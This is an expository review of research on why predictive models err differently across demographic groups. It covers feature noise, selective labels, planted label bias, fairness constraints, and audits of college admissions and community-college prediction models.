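Recorded inputs can also be inaccurate. Errors unsurprisingly differ between groups if one group's inputs are noisier. But Khani and Liang (2020) proved in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that a gap appears even when the noise is the same for everyone, the labels are correct, the data are unlimited and the true relationship is identical in both groups.

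Consider a university that wants to estimate applicants' knowledge from an exam score, which is knowledge plus luck. The gap arises in four steps:

1. Luck averages zero in each group, so each group's average score is correct.
2. People with very high scores were mostly lucky, so on average they know less than their scores suggest. People with very low scores know more.
3. A regression therefore minimises its error by moving every prediction part of the way from the score towards the average. This is regression to the mean.
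4. A group-blind regression moves everyone towards the average of the whole population. If one group knows more on average, this lowers its predictions too far and raises the other group's too far.

The gap between the groups' average errors equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from noise, multiplied by the difference between the groups' true averages. In Khani and Liang's example, the true averages are 1 and 4, and the lower-scoring group is twice as large, so the overall average is 2. Noise accounts for 3/11 of the variance, so the regression moves each score 3/11 of the way towards 2. It over-predicts the lower-scoring group by 0.27 on average and under-predicts the higher-scoring group by 0.55, a gap of 0.82. The smaller group has the larger error because its average is further from the overall average.

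If the regression includes group membership, it moves each score towards the average of the applicant's group, and the gap disappears. But two applicants with the same knowledge then get different predictions. At a true value of 2.5, the average prediction is 1.6 for someone in the lower group and 3.4 for someone in the higher group. Khani and Liang also show that if the groups' true averages become equal, the group-blind regression's gap vanishes at once, while the group-aware regression continues to favour the formerly higher group until new data outweigh the old.

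Khani and Liang's theorems cover only linear regression, but the problem affects every model class. The best prediction from a noisy score depends on how true values are distributed among the people who take the exam, and this differs between groups. A flexible group-blind model can do somewhat better than a straight line because the score is itself a proxy for group membership. In the numerical example, a score of 5 almost certainly belongs to someone in the higher group, so the best curve moves it towards 4 instead of 2. With normally distributed values, the best curve reduces the gap from 0.82 to about 0.65. Averaging two independent exam scores, which halves the variance of the noise, would reduce the gap to 0.47 even with a straight line. Khani and Liang also recommend repeated measurements, which let analysts estimate the noise and correct for it.

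They also added artificial noise to three real data sets, on crime rates in US communities, law students' grades and secondary-school students' grades. When group membership was not an input, the gap between groups' average errors grew with the noise in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, whose averages were already similar. All of these tests used linear regression, so they do not measure how much of the gap a forest would have removed.

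### Inputs that predict well for only one group

Groups can also differ in which inputs are informative. *Unfair AI* (Haider, Clifton and Zhou, 2022) simulates college admissions with a privileged and an unprivileged group. Test scores distinguish students who will succeed from those who won't only in the privileged group. School grades distinguish them in the unprivileged group, but less reliably. The groups are the same size, the labels are correct, and 25% of each group will succeed. Group membership is not an input.

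The two groups have equal base rates, so any difference in the share of students selected is group-level bias in the yes-or-no predictions. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the inputs as independent among students with the same outcome, selected 21.1% of the privileged group and 15.4% of the unprivileged group. A decision tree with up to five levels of questions selected 21.7% of each group, so its group-level bias was zero.

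The tree still made more mistakes about unprivileged students. Its false positive rate was 9.0% for them and 2.0% for the privileged group. These rates and the selection rates imply that it selected about 60% of the unprivileged students who would succeed and 81% of the privileged ones. Naive Bayes had selected only about 40% of the successful unprivileged students, so flexibility helped a good deal. But the benefit depended on the base rate. When half of each group would succeed, the tree selected 52.5% of the privileged group and 57.9% of the unprivileged group, while naive Bayes selected nearly equal shares of the two groups.

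Unequal information does more harm when places are scarce. Students whose inputs are weakly predictive get scores close to the base rate, so few of them reach a high cut-off. When Haider and colleagues ranked students by naive Bayes score and admitted the top 10%, 14.9% of the privileged group and 5.1% of the unprivileged group got in. A perfectly calibrated forest could have the same problem, since calibration requires middling scores for people whose outcomes are uncertain. Better information about the unprivileged students would spread out their scores, and Haider and colleagues recommend involving the affected groups in finding inputs that provide it.

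Their evidence that real inputs differ this much is weaker. In the COMPAS data, a model that used only the number of juvenile felonies correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend for 61% of white defendants and 50% of Black defendants. But 39% of white defendants and 51% of Black defendants reoffended, so always guessing the more common outcome in each group would be about as accurate. The difference in accuracy may therefore come from the different reoffending rates rather than from the input.

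### Outcomes recorded only for some people

Selective labels can make a model's predictions wrong even if every recorded outcome is accurate. A bank's model learns how often approved applicants with given inputs default, but to decide on new applications, the bank needs the default rate among all applicants with those inputs. More data and a more flexible model bring the predictions closer to the rate among approved applicants, which may differ from the rate among all applicants.

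The two rates agree if loan officers used only the recorded inputs, because approved and rejected applicants with the same inputs then differ only by chance. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats this case as a standard missing-data problem, which analysts can correct by giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble rejected ones. The correction works only if some applicants of every kind were approved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely realistic, because people whom every expert would reject never enter the labelled data. A model can only extrapolate to these people, and the recorded outcomes can't show whether a linear model, which continues its slope, or a random forest, which levels off, does so correctly.

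Decision-makers often use information that nobody records, and the resulting error can run in a surprising direction. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, analysed police searches for contraband. Suppose half of all pedestrians with the same recorded details behave suspiciously, and 30% of these carry contraband, compared with 10% of the rest. The true rate is 20% among both Black and white pedestrians. Police search white pedestrians only if they behave suspiciously, but search every Black pedestrian. The records include race but not behaviour. A model that fits them perfectly then makes one of these predictions, depending on the label and the sample:

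| What the model predicts | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, fitted only to people searched | 30% | 20% |
| Whether police search the person | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband found, counting everyone not searched as having none | 15% | 20% |

The model fitted only to people searched is correct for Black pedestrians and 10 points too high for white ones, although the police were biased against Black pedestrians. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that, for a model that includes race, more police bias against Black pedestrians leads to lower predicted risk for them. The same logic applies in hiring, where bias produces fewer records. If a manager hires Black applicants only when they show exceptional promise that isn't recorded in their files, those hired do well, and a model fitted to people hired overestimates other Black applicants with similar files.

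With the other two labels, the model inherits the bias of the police. Rambachan and Roth confirmed both patterns in logistic regression simulations based on New York's stop-and-frisk records. Their proofs assume that the police judge risk accurately apart from random error, and that a search correctly records whether someone had contraband. None of the errors in the table comes from a poor fit, so a more flexible model would not correct them.

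Recording outcomes for only some people can reverse a model's ranking of people by risk. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* studied neural networks that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to detect blocked arteries. When a recording looks normal, doctors usually need other warning signs, such as symptoms or blood results, before they order the invasive test that confirms a diagnosis. Among tested patients, those with normal-looking recordings can therefore have more of the kinds of disease that the recordings do not show than those with abnormal-looking ones.

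Three networks trained on tested patients predicted which tested patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. AUC is the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among untested patients, the same networks had AUCs of only 0.38 to 0.48 for predicting serious heart problems or death within 30 days. A network trained at another hospital to detect complete blockages, which recordings tend to show more clearly, had an AUC of 0.64 on the tested patients and 0.71 on the untested ones. An analyst who had outcomes only for the tested patients would therefore have chosen a network that did worse on the untested patients.

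The study measured different outcomes in tested and untested patients, which makes the comparison less exact, and it did not compare demographic groups. But its simulation used a single outcome and the exact risk among tested patients, so there was no fitting error. When testing depended strongly on unrecorded signs, the AUC among untested patients still fell to 0.38, which means that patients with the outcome tended to be ranked below those without it. Reweighting the tested patients by their true chances of being tested, which depended on the unrecorded signs, prevented this reversal, but reweighting them by their recorded inputs did not.

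Selectively recorded outcomes also affect audits. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing a credit model only on approved borrowers systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) raises the same concern about pretrial risk scores, because courts learn whether defendants fail to appear only if a judge releases them.

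When decisions depended on unrecorded information, an auditor can often give only a range of possible values. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends this approach to measures of accuracy and fairness. Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants and 10% of those default. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 6%, if no rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 46%, if all of them would have. If the auditor assumes that rejected applicants would default between one and three times as often as approved ones, the range narrows to 10% to 18%. Fitting the approved borrowers' records more closely would not narrow either range.

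## Experiments that plant a known bias in the data

Auditors of real records rarely have the target, so some researchers plant the bias themselves. They take a data set, treat its labels as the truth and set part of it aside for testing. They corrupt the rest in a known way, for instance by changing some women's recorded outcomes from good to bad, and train models on the corrupted data. They compare the models' predictions with the untouched labels in the test data.

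This design distinguishes a model that recovers the truth from one that fits the corrupted records. But the researchers invented the corruption, and real recording errors may follow patterns that nobody simulated. The test labels can also be biased before the researchers add any bias. An experiment on the COMPAS data, for example, uses rearrest as the true measure of reoffending.

### Three biases in seven data sets

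Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran experiments of this kind on seven data sets. Five are tables of records about income, reoffending, crime in US communities, employment and German bank loans. The researchers trained a regression, a support vector machine (which finds the boundary that best separates two outcomes) and a random forest on these tables. The other two data sets contain chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, and the researchers trained deep neural networks on them. No model had group membership as an input. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

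They studied three biases:

- For under-representation, they deleted some of the disadvantaged group's training records, up to all of them.
- For label bias, they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. A positive label here means an outcome that brings a benefit, such as a loan or medical attention.
- For proxy features, they measured how well the other inputs predict group membership, and then removed the strongest proxies one at a time.

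Their main measure is the gap in true positive rates between groups. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members with a positive outcome whom the model classifies as positive, so the gap in false negative rates is the same size. The table shows the true positive gap in percentage points. Cells with three numbers give results for the regression, the support vector machine and the forest, in that order. Proxy strength is the AUC for predicting group membership from the other inputs.

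| Data (disadvantaged group) | Proxy strength | No planted bias | Group left out of training | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (women) | 0.93 | 8 / 8 / 10 | 21 / 25 / 30 | 21 / 18 / 20 | 55 / 56 / 57 |
| Income (unmarried) | 0.99 | 36 / 34 / 31 | 29 / 27 / 16 | 43 / 39 / 37 | 63 / 65 / 66 |
| Community crime (non-white) | 0.98 | 33 / 32 / 33 | 28 / 31 / 16 | 39 / 40 / 42 | 67 / 69 / 67 |
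| German loans (25 or younger) | 0.79 | 7 / 6 / 3 | 6 / 4 / 3 | 10 / 6 / 11 | 25 / 26 / 32 |
| COMPAS (Black defendants) | 0.69 | 17 / 18 / 15 | 16 / 13 / 11 | 21 / 21 / 15 | 15 / 0 / 15 |
| Employment (non-white) | 0.68 | 5 / 4 / 2 | 5 / 4 / 2 | 5 / 6 / 2 | 9 / 9 / 6 |
| Chest X-rays (women) | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin photographs (dark skin) | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

The forest was no more robust to false labels than the regression. Averaged over the six tabular comparisons, flipping a fifth of the positive labels widened the gap by about 5 points for each of the three model classes. Flipping all of them widened it by 21 points for the regression and 25 for the forest. This fits the earlier argument that a flexible model converges on whatever the records contain.

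Under-representation mattered much less. Deleting 80% of the group's records changed no gap in the tabular data by more than 5 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. Only leaving the group out entirely had large effects, in both directions. They were largest for the forest, whose gap grew by 20 points for women in the income data but shrank by 15 points for unmarried people and by 17 in the crime data. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature overemphasises under-representation in training data. Their main text relies on the regression results, and the conclusion is less secure for a forest trained with no examples of a group.

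Leaving a group out of the training data can shrink a gap because the model then applies the other group's patterns to the missing group. In the income data, 45% of married people but 7% of unmarried people are high earners. A forest trained only on married people probably predicts high incomes more readily. It identified 51% of the unmarried high earners, compared with 35% when the training data included unmarried people.

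### Why strong proxies make label bias worse

When a group-blind model's inputs nearly identify a group, few people outside the group have similar inputs, so wrongly labeling its members as negative lowers the model's predictions for that group alone. In the income data, changing all of women's positive labels to negative cut the regression's true positive rate from 53% to 5% for women, but only from 61% to 60% for men.

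With weak proxies, the false labels lower the predictions for everyone. In the COMPAS data, where the positive outcome is not reoffending, flipping all of Black defendants' positive labels reduced the regression's true positive rate from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The support vector machine classified every defendant as a future reoffender, so its gap between the races was zero. Someone who compared models only by that gap would have chosen it.

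Removing strong proxies made the gap grow more slowly as Ceccon and colleagues flipped more labels. Dropping one input greatly reduced the gap between married and unmarried people in the income data but had almost no effect in the employment data, where proxies were already weak. But the COMPAS results suggest that weaker proxies can spread the damage across both groups without removing it.

Group-level prediction bias is also different from the gap in true positive rates. For yes-or-no predictions, it is the difference between the groups' predicted positive shares minus the difference between their true positive shares. In the income data, 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, a difference of 20 points. When every positive label for women was flipped, the regression's predicted shares differed by 25 points, so its group-level bias was about 5 points, compared with −2 before the flip.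 The gap in true positive rates was much larger, at 55 points. Few women in the data are high earners, so missing nearly all of them changes the average prediction for women by only a few points.

### When more data can hurt a group

If a group's labels are biased, adding its members to the training data also adds false labels. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are flipped, the group can be better off left out of training. For the regression and the image networks, the gap was smaller in six of eight comparisons when the group was left out.

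Most of those differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The clearest came from leaving out unmarried people, which reduced the gap by 13 points, with a standard deviation of 6. But leaving them out had also reduced the gap by 7 points when the labels were correct, so the false labels account for only about half of the reduction.

The forest results in the paper's appendix are more striking but also more mixed. In the crime data, the forest's gap was 16 points when it was trained without the disadvantaged communities and 42 points when it was trained with their partly false labels. It correctly identified 75% of the low-crime communities in that group in the first case and 47% in the second. In the income data, the gap for women was larger when the forest was trained without them (30 points) than when it was trained with their partly false labels (20 points), so the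 flawed records still contained useful information about women. Adding people with biased labels can therefore hurt a group, but how often it does depends on the data and the model.

### A constraint that can recover the truth

A fairness constraint might correct an error that a more flexible model would only reproduce. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied equal opportunity, a constraint that requires equal true positive rates across groups. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the classifier that is most accurate on the biased records while satisfying this constraint is also the best possible classifier for the true outcomes.

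Suppose an employer wants to predict who will do well in a job from records of 2,000 past employees, 1,500 in group A and 500 in group B. The best possible rule predicts success for half of each group and is correct for 80% of people. But managers have rated half of group B's good performers as poor.

| Group | Best rule predicts | People | Did well | Recorded as doing well | Recorded as doing badly |
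|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 750 | 600 | 600 | 150 |
| A | Failure | 750 | 150 | 150 | 600 |
| B | Success | 250 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| B | Failure | 250 | 50 | 25 | 225 |

Without a constraint, a flexible model that minimises errors against these records predicts failure for everyone in group B. Even for the 250 most promising people in B, predicting failure produces 100 errors against the records, while predicting success would produce 150. Half of group B actually did well, so the predicted success rate is 50 percentage points too low.

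The constraint changes this in two steps:

1. The best rule satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased records. It predicts success for 600 of the 750 recorded successes in group A and 100 of the 125 in group B, which is 80% in both. This works because the managers were equally likely to misrate a good performer whatever that person's inputs were.
2. Predicting failure for all of group B gives it a true positive rate of zero, so the constraint would require the same for group A. That would save 50 recorded errors in B but add 450 in A. The best rule therefore has fewer recorded errors.

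Blum and Stangl's condition generalises this comparison. Let r be group B's share of the population, η the best rule's error rate, and ν the share of B's positive labels that are wrong. If false labels are the only bias, the constraint recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

In the example, r is 0.25, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.5, so the two terms are 0.45 and −0.05. The condition is easier to meet when group B is small, because the correctly labelled group then has more influence. If B makes up no more than a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, recovery is possible however many of B's positive labels are wrong, short of all of them. The theorem also allows B's positive or negative examples to be missing at different rates. (Ceccon and colleagues, in contrast, deleted records regardless of their labels.)

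Similar fixes are less reliable. Equalised odds, another name for equal error rates, works when positive examples are missing but fails when they are mislabelled. In the example, the best rule's recorded false positive rate is 20% in group A (150 of 750) but 40% in group B (150 of 375), because the misrated good performers count as false positives. Equalised odds therefore excludes the best rule.

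Another fix gives more weight to group B's positive examples until the two groups have the same proportion of positives. Blum and Stangl show that this corrects for either missing or mislabelled positives alone, but can fail when label bias and missing records occur together. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified. The records list half of B's qualified people as unqualified and omit two-thirds of its unqualified people. A quarter of B's remaining records are still positive, as in group A, so the weights stay the same even though half of B's qualified people are mislabelled.

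### Where the recovery breaks down

Blum and Stangl's theorem assumes unlimited data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested how much data is needed to recover the best classifier. They simulated a population with a 20% minority and three inputs, deleted some of the minority's positive examples, and fitted a logistic regression with an equalised odds constraint. They then measured how often its predictions matched the best classifier's.

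| Training examples | Average agreement with the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

With 300 examples and 90% of the minority's positives deleted, agreement for the minority was only about 64%. With 3,000 examples, the unconstrained model still did better than the constrained one when 20% or fewer of the minority's positives were deleted. These results come from a regression with seven parameters, and Akpinar and colleagues expect more complex models to need even more data.

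A difference in base rates did more damage. In one simulation, the best classifier selected 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, and 40% of the minority's positives were deleted. The constrained model agreed with the best classifier for only 42% of the minority, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The best classifier is wrong 40% of the time, which implies true positive rates of 86% for the majority and 60% for the minority. The constraint requires these rates to be equal, as does equal opportunity, so both exclude the best classifier however much data there is.

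Akpinar and colleagues found that equalised odds also failed when labels were noisier in one group than in the other. This agrees with Blum and Stangl's earlier result that equalised odds cannot correct mislabelled positives, and it does not contradict their theorem about equal opportunity. Other kinds of damage to the data were less serious unless they were extreme. When one input was missing for some of the minority, agreement mostly stayed above 95%, but it fell to about 64% when the input was missing for the whole minority.

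One demonstration shows why the clean test set matters. The researchers deleted some of one group's examples and used a method that removes correlations between group membership and the other inputs. The method seemed to help more as the bias increased when it was tested on the biased data, but it did not significantly improve accuracy on the clean data.

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan varied the amount and type of bias in simulated data. Once they accounted for bias in the data and labels, fairness often improved accuracy, which challenges the common view that the two conflict. *How to be fair?* (2024) does not treat this as a general cure, and reports that they acknowledge an important limit. Under selection bias, which affects who enters the data, every fairness method they tested failed except one that also learns from unlabelled examples. One NeurIPS reviewer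 of *Unlocking Fairness* objected that all the experiments used synthetic data and that this method assumes the unlabelled data are fair.

More recent results for images are also discouraging. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) planted label bias in face photographs. As the bias rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 85% to 77%, and its gap on an equal-error-rate measure grew from 9 to 29 points. Four existing alternatives, including FairBatch, which adjusts the mix of training examples to meet a fairness criterion, had gaps of 29 to 30 points at a bias of 0.4, and none clearly improved on ordinary training.

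### The belief behind the constraint

Blum and Stangl's result depends on the assumption that the best classifier selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate in each, which means that the groups have equal true base rates. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends their theorem to any data distribution and any model class, but still requires that the most accurate classifier in the class is already fair.

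The biased records cannot confirm this. In the employer example, they list 100 of the 250 most promising people in group B as having done well. This could mean that 200 did well and managers misrated half of them, or that only 100 did well and the ratings are correct. If the inputs are the same in both cases, each model makes the same predictions in both, and each audit against the records gives the same result. The equal opportunity constraint leads to the same rule in both cases, which predicts success for all 250. That rule is right about 200 of them in the first case but only 100 in the second, where predicting failure for all 250 would have been more accurate.

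Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain this problem by distinguishing people's true characteristics, which nobody can observe directly, from the measurements in the data. They describe two possible assumptions about how these are related. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are essentially accurate. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially the same in their true characteristics, so differences in the data reflect biased measurement.

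They prove that if the groups really are nearly equal, giving them nearly equal decisions overall is non-discriminatory, meaning that the decisions don't distort how the groups truly compare. If the groups differ and biased measurement only exaggerates the difference, the same policy treats the better-performing group worse than its true performance warrants. Blum and Stangl's assumption of equal base rates is a narrower version of "we're all equal" that applies to a single outcome.

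Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of this assumption. A college might accept that applicants from different backgrounds now differ in achievement, but decide not to penalize applicants for the effects of bad schools. That decision could justify a constraint on admissions, but it would not make the constrained predictions more accurate, because the constraint can recover the truth only if the groups are in fact equal.

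Ceccon and colleagues tried to detect label bias from the records alone. Their measure compares how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group, and it rose with the amount of planted bias in nearly every data set. But the same signal could appear when the labels are correct, if one group's outcomes are harder to predict from the available inputs. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish corrupted data from accurate data about groups that differ.

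Evidence for equal base rates has to come from outside the training records. Blum and Stangl cite research on some alleged crimes that occur at similar rates across groups but lead to very different arrest rates. This research supports using a constraint that assumes equal base rates for those crimes, but it would not justify the same constraint for another crime or for loan defaults.

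## Audits of education predictions under regression and machine learning

Outside planted-bias experiments, researchers have to work with the outcomes that institutions record. They have done so in college admissions for about sixty years. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, critics asked whether admission tests discriminated against Black applicants, and testing researchers looked for a way to measure such discrimination.

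### Cleary's test

In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) proposed a measure that researchers still use. An analyst fits one regression line to predict college grades from test scores for all students together, then checks whether a group's grades fall consistently above or below it. If they do, the test is biased for that group. This is group-level prediction bias measured against recorded grades, and testing researchers call it differential prediction.

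Cleary applied the measure to the SAT, the main US admission test, using the grades of Black and white students at three integrated colleges. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) report in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that Cleary identified Black students using information from an admissions office, a list kept by the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. At two colleges in the eastern US, the regression lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, the SAT over-predicted Black students' grades, an error in their favour.

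Much larger studies have since found the same direction of error. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT®*, analysed more than 223,000 students at 171 four-year colleges. SAT scores and high school grades together over-predicted first-year grades for underrepresented minority students, for men, and for students whose parents had less education. They slightly under-predicted women's grades. (Studies in this field usually subtract the prediction from the actual grade, so a negative number in their tables means over-prediction.)

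### Why a group's grades miss the line

Unreliable test scores can produce this pattern without any flaw in the test's content. A regression moves noisy scores towards the overall average, which over-predicts the lower-scoring group. *A Note on Minority Group Test Bias Studies* (Reilly, 1973) pointed out that the two groups should have parallel regression lines at different heights even if the outcome is another version of the same test. Suppose 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences and the rest is luck. If the groups' averages are 100 points apart, their lines will be 20 points apart, and Cleary's method will classify the test as a biased predictor of another version of itself.

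Linn and Werts (1971), in *Errors of Inference Due to Errors of Measurement*, warned more generally that analysis of covariance, which Cleary used to compare the lines, can lead to wrong conclusions if analysts ignore measurement error.

A formula that the psychologist Richard Darlington published in 1971, and that Hutchinson and Mitchell reproduce, shows how demanding Cleary's criterion is for a weak test. With r for correlation, a test meets the criterion only if

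r(group, test) = r(group, grades) / r(test, grades)

Suppose group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with grades, and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with grades. For a common regression line to predict both groups' grades without bias, membership must have a correlation of 0.4 with test scores, which means the groups must differ twice as much on the test as in grades. If they differ by less, the line over-predicts grades for the group with the lower grades.

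Omitted variables are the other main explanation. Marini and colleagues list the quality of early schooling and the home environment among the candidates, but say the precise source is hard to isolate. In *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, Mbekeani and Koretz tested one candidate directly by following students who graduated from New York City's public high schools in 2011 and enrolled at the City University of New York. Once their model accounted for the characteristics of each student's high school, it no longer over-predicted the grades of Black and Hispanic students relative to others from the same school. The over-prediction was instead associated with the share of Black and Hispanic students at the school.

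In these data, the apparent difference between races was a difference between schools. A forest that has only individual test scores can't correct for this, because students from different schools can have the same scores. A plain regression can, once an analyst adds the school variables. But those variables are proxies, so when the correction lowers the predictions for a school's students, it also lowers them for the students who will do well.

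### A regression and a forest in Virginia

Many colleges now use predictions about enrolled students to decide whom to offer tutoring or advice. *Big Data on Campus* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2021) compared simple and complex models for this task and found that the complex ones did not necessarily predict better. Choices about the sample and the inputs mattered more.

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, looked at race using records from Virginia's community colleges. They built two logistic regressions. One used 287 inputs and 5.2 million course records from 2014 to 2019 to predict whether a student would earn at least a C in a course. The other used 294 inputs and data on about 386,000 students to predict whether a student would complete a degree or certificate within six years. Neither included race in its basic version. The researchers fitted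 both models to earlier students and tested them on later ones.

Suppose a college flags the 30% of course records with the lowest predicted scores. Among those, Black students passed 47.2% of the time and white students 53.8%. In the degree model, the figures were 3.4% and 4.1%. Bird and colleagues conclude that some Black students would miss out on support while white students at lower risk received it. (A few sentences in the paper give the direction the other way round, but the figures show Black students doing worse than white students with similar scores.)

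They also used a simulation to estimate how many students this affects. They removed the flagged white student with the highest score, added the unflagged Black student with the lowest, and repeated the swap until the two flagged groups had the same success rate. When the bottom tenth of course records were flagged, the swaps raised the number of flagged Black students by 23.3% and cut the number of flagged white students by 14%.

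Both calculations probably overstate the model's error, because they compare averages across everyone below a cut-off. Suppose the scores are exactly right, and flagged students have either a 30% or a 60% chance of passing. If half the flagged Black students are at 30% but only a quarter of the flagged white students are, the pass rates will be 45% and 52.5%. Perfectly accurate scores could produce a gap about as large as the one in the course data. The narrow bands of scores that Bird and colleagues plotted are better evidence. In the course data, white students passed significantly more often than Black students in nearly every band, so the model did over-predict Black students' success relative to white students'. In the degree data, the two groups' outcomes within each band were much closer, except at high scores.

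The estimated size of the bias also changed between versions of the paper. In the 2023 working paper, the degree model's bias was nearly four times as large with the bottom tenth flagged as with the bottom half, and the course model's bias was about the same at every cut-off. In the journal version, *Are algorithms biased in education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) report a ratio of more than five for degrees and the reverse pattern for courses. In both versions, too few Black students near the cut-off would receive support. The figures here are from the working paper, and its estimates for particular cut-offs are less trustworthy than the direction of the bias.

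Bird and colleagues also fitted random forests to the same records. The table compares how well each model ranked students within each race, as measured by AUC.

| Outcome | Model | White students | Black students | Black AUC lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.777 | 3.0% |
| Course | Random forest | 0.814 | 0.787 | 3.3% |
| Degree | Logistic regression | 0.893 | 0.880 | 1.5% |
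| Degree | Random forest | 0.902 | 0.891 | 1.3% |

The forest ranked students of both races about 1% better, and the difference between the races barely changed. Among the students at highest risk, the forest had slightly less calibration bias than the regression for courses, but apparently more for degrees. At higher cut-offs, the two models were similar.

This comparison holds the records fixed, as Chen and colleagues' analysis requires, and it suggests that an overly simple model class was not the main source of the racial gap. A forest might make more difference with cruder inputs. The Virginia regressions already included variables such as the trend in a student's grades and the term-to-term variation in completion rates, which probably left fewer patterns for a forest to add.

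### Looking for the cause

Bird and colleagues tested several explanations, mostly by refitting the regressions.

Black students are a minority in the data, so the coefficients might mainly reflect what predicts success for everyone else. To test this, the researchers cut the number of other students until the two groups were the same size. The bias barely changed in course predictions, and in degree predictions it rose among the students at highest risk. Duplicating Black students' records or giving them more weight made little difference either. These results fit Ceccon and colleagues' finding that deleting part of a group's records did much less damage than corrupting the group's labels.

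Another possibility was that Black and white students choose different courses, so that "success" means different things for them. Black students were relatively more likely to take courses in which white students had high pass rates, and to enter degree programmes in which white students had low completion rates. But fitting a separate model for each of the five most popular courses usually increased the bias slightly. Separate models for the five most popular programmes didn't consistently reduce it, although it nearly disappeared in one, an associate degree in science.

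The most informative test separated new students from returning ones, and the bias was more than twice as large for new students. A new student has no college grades, completed credits or withdrawals on record, so the course model filled in zeros for those inputs. Black students were also more likely to have been enrolled for only one term, by 17% in the course data and 25% in the degree data. Consistent with the larger bias for new students, the course with clearly the least bias among the five popular ones was a second English course that students normally can't take in their first term.

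This does not prove that missing history causes the bias, because new students also differ from returning ones in other ways. Missing history is still the most promising explanation in the study, and it fits the earlier mathematical result that a group-blind model can correct a group's predictions only as far as its inputs allow. Fitting a separate model to new students gave only a modest improvement, since that model used no more information about them than the general one.

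Bird and colleagues suspect that the available records are also less useful in general for predicting Black students' success. When they fitted separate regressions for each race, most measures of fit were lower for Black students, though one measure for the course model was slightly higher (0.216 against 0.209). They suggest adding high school transcripts, surveys of new students, or data on how students use online course platforms. Less informative inputs can explain why a model ranks Black students less accurately, but for the model to over-predict their success, the inputs must also omit something that differs on average between the groups.

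### Why adding race helped in only one model

Including race substantially reduced calibration bias in the course model, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but slightly increased it in the degree model. Bird and colleagues treat this difference as a sign that algorithmic bias depends heavily on context, but their coefficients explain much of it.

In the course model, the coefficient for being Black was −0.3, which means about 26% lower odds of passing than the other inputs would predict. For a student with an otherwise even chance, that lowers the prediction from 50% to about 43%. In the degree model, the coefficient was −0.03 and not statistically significant, and it would lower the same prediction only to about 49%. Adding race changed little in the degree model because the other inputs already accounted for nearly all of the average difference between the groups, even though that difference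 was larger to begin with (39.2% of white students and 22.4% of Black students completed a degree).

Fitting a separate model for each race also reduced the bias for courses. For degrees, it increased the bias considerably at most cut-offs, apparently because of how the researchers applied the cut-off. With separate models, the bottom tenth of scores contained exactly a tenth of each race, whereas in the combined degree model it contained far more than a tenth of Black students. The separate models therefore flagged fewer Black students than their risk warranted, even if each student's prediction was as good as before. The AUC for Black students barely changed, from 0.8802 to 0.8799.

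### A national sample and four model classes

In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) studied a national sample of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. They predicted which of those who attended a four-year college would have a bachelor's degree eight years after their expected high school graduation. The 27 inputs included grades, family background and characteristics of the high school. They fitted a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a single decision tree and a random forest, and averaged the results over 30 random splits of the data.

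All four model classes were right about 77% of the time, with no significant differences in accuracy between them. The size of the racial gaps varied somewhat by model and by measure, but all four models were generally less favourable to Black and Hispanic students. These are the random forest's results:

| Group | Earned a degree | Predicted to earn one | Graduates predicted to fail | Non-graduates predicted to succeed |
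|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

Among students who did not graduate, the random forest predicted success far more often for white and Asian students. It did so for about two-thirds of the white students but only a third of the Black students.

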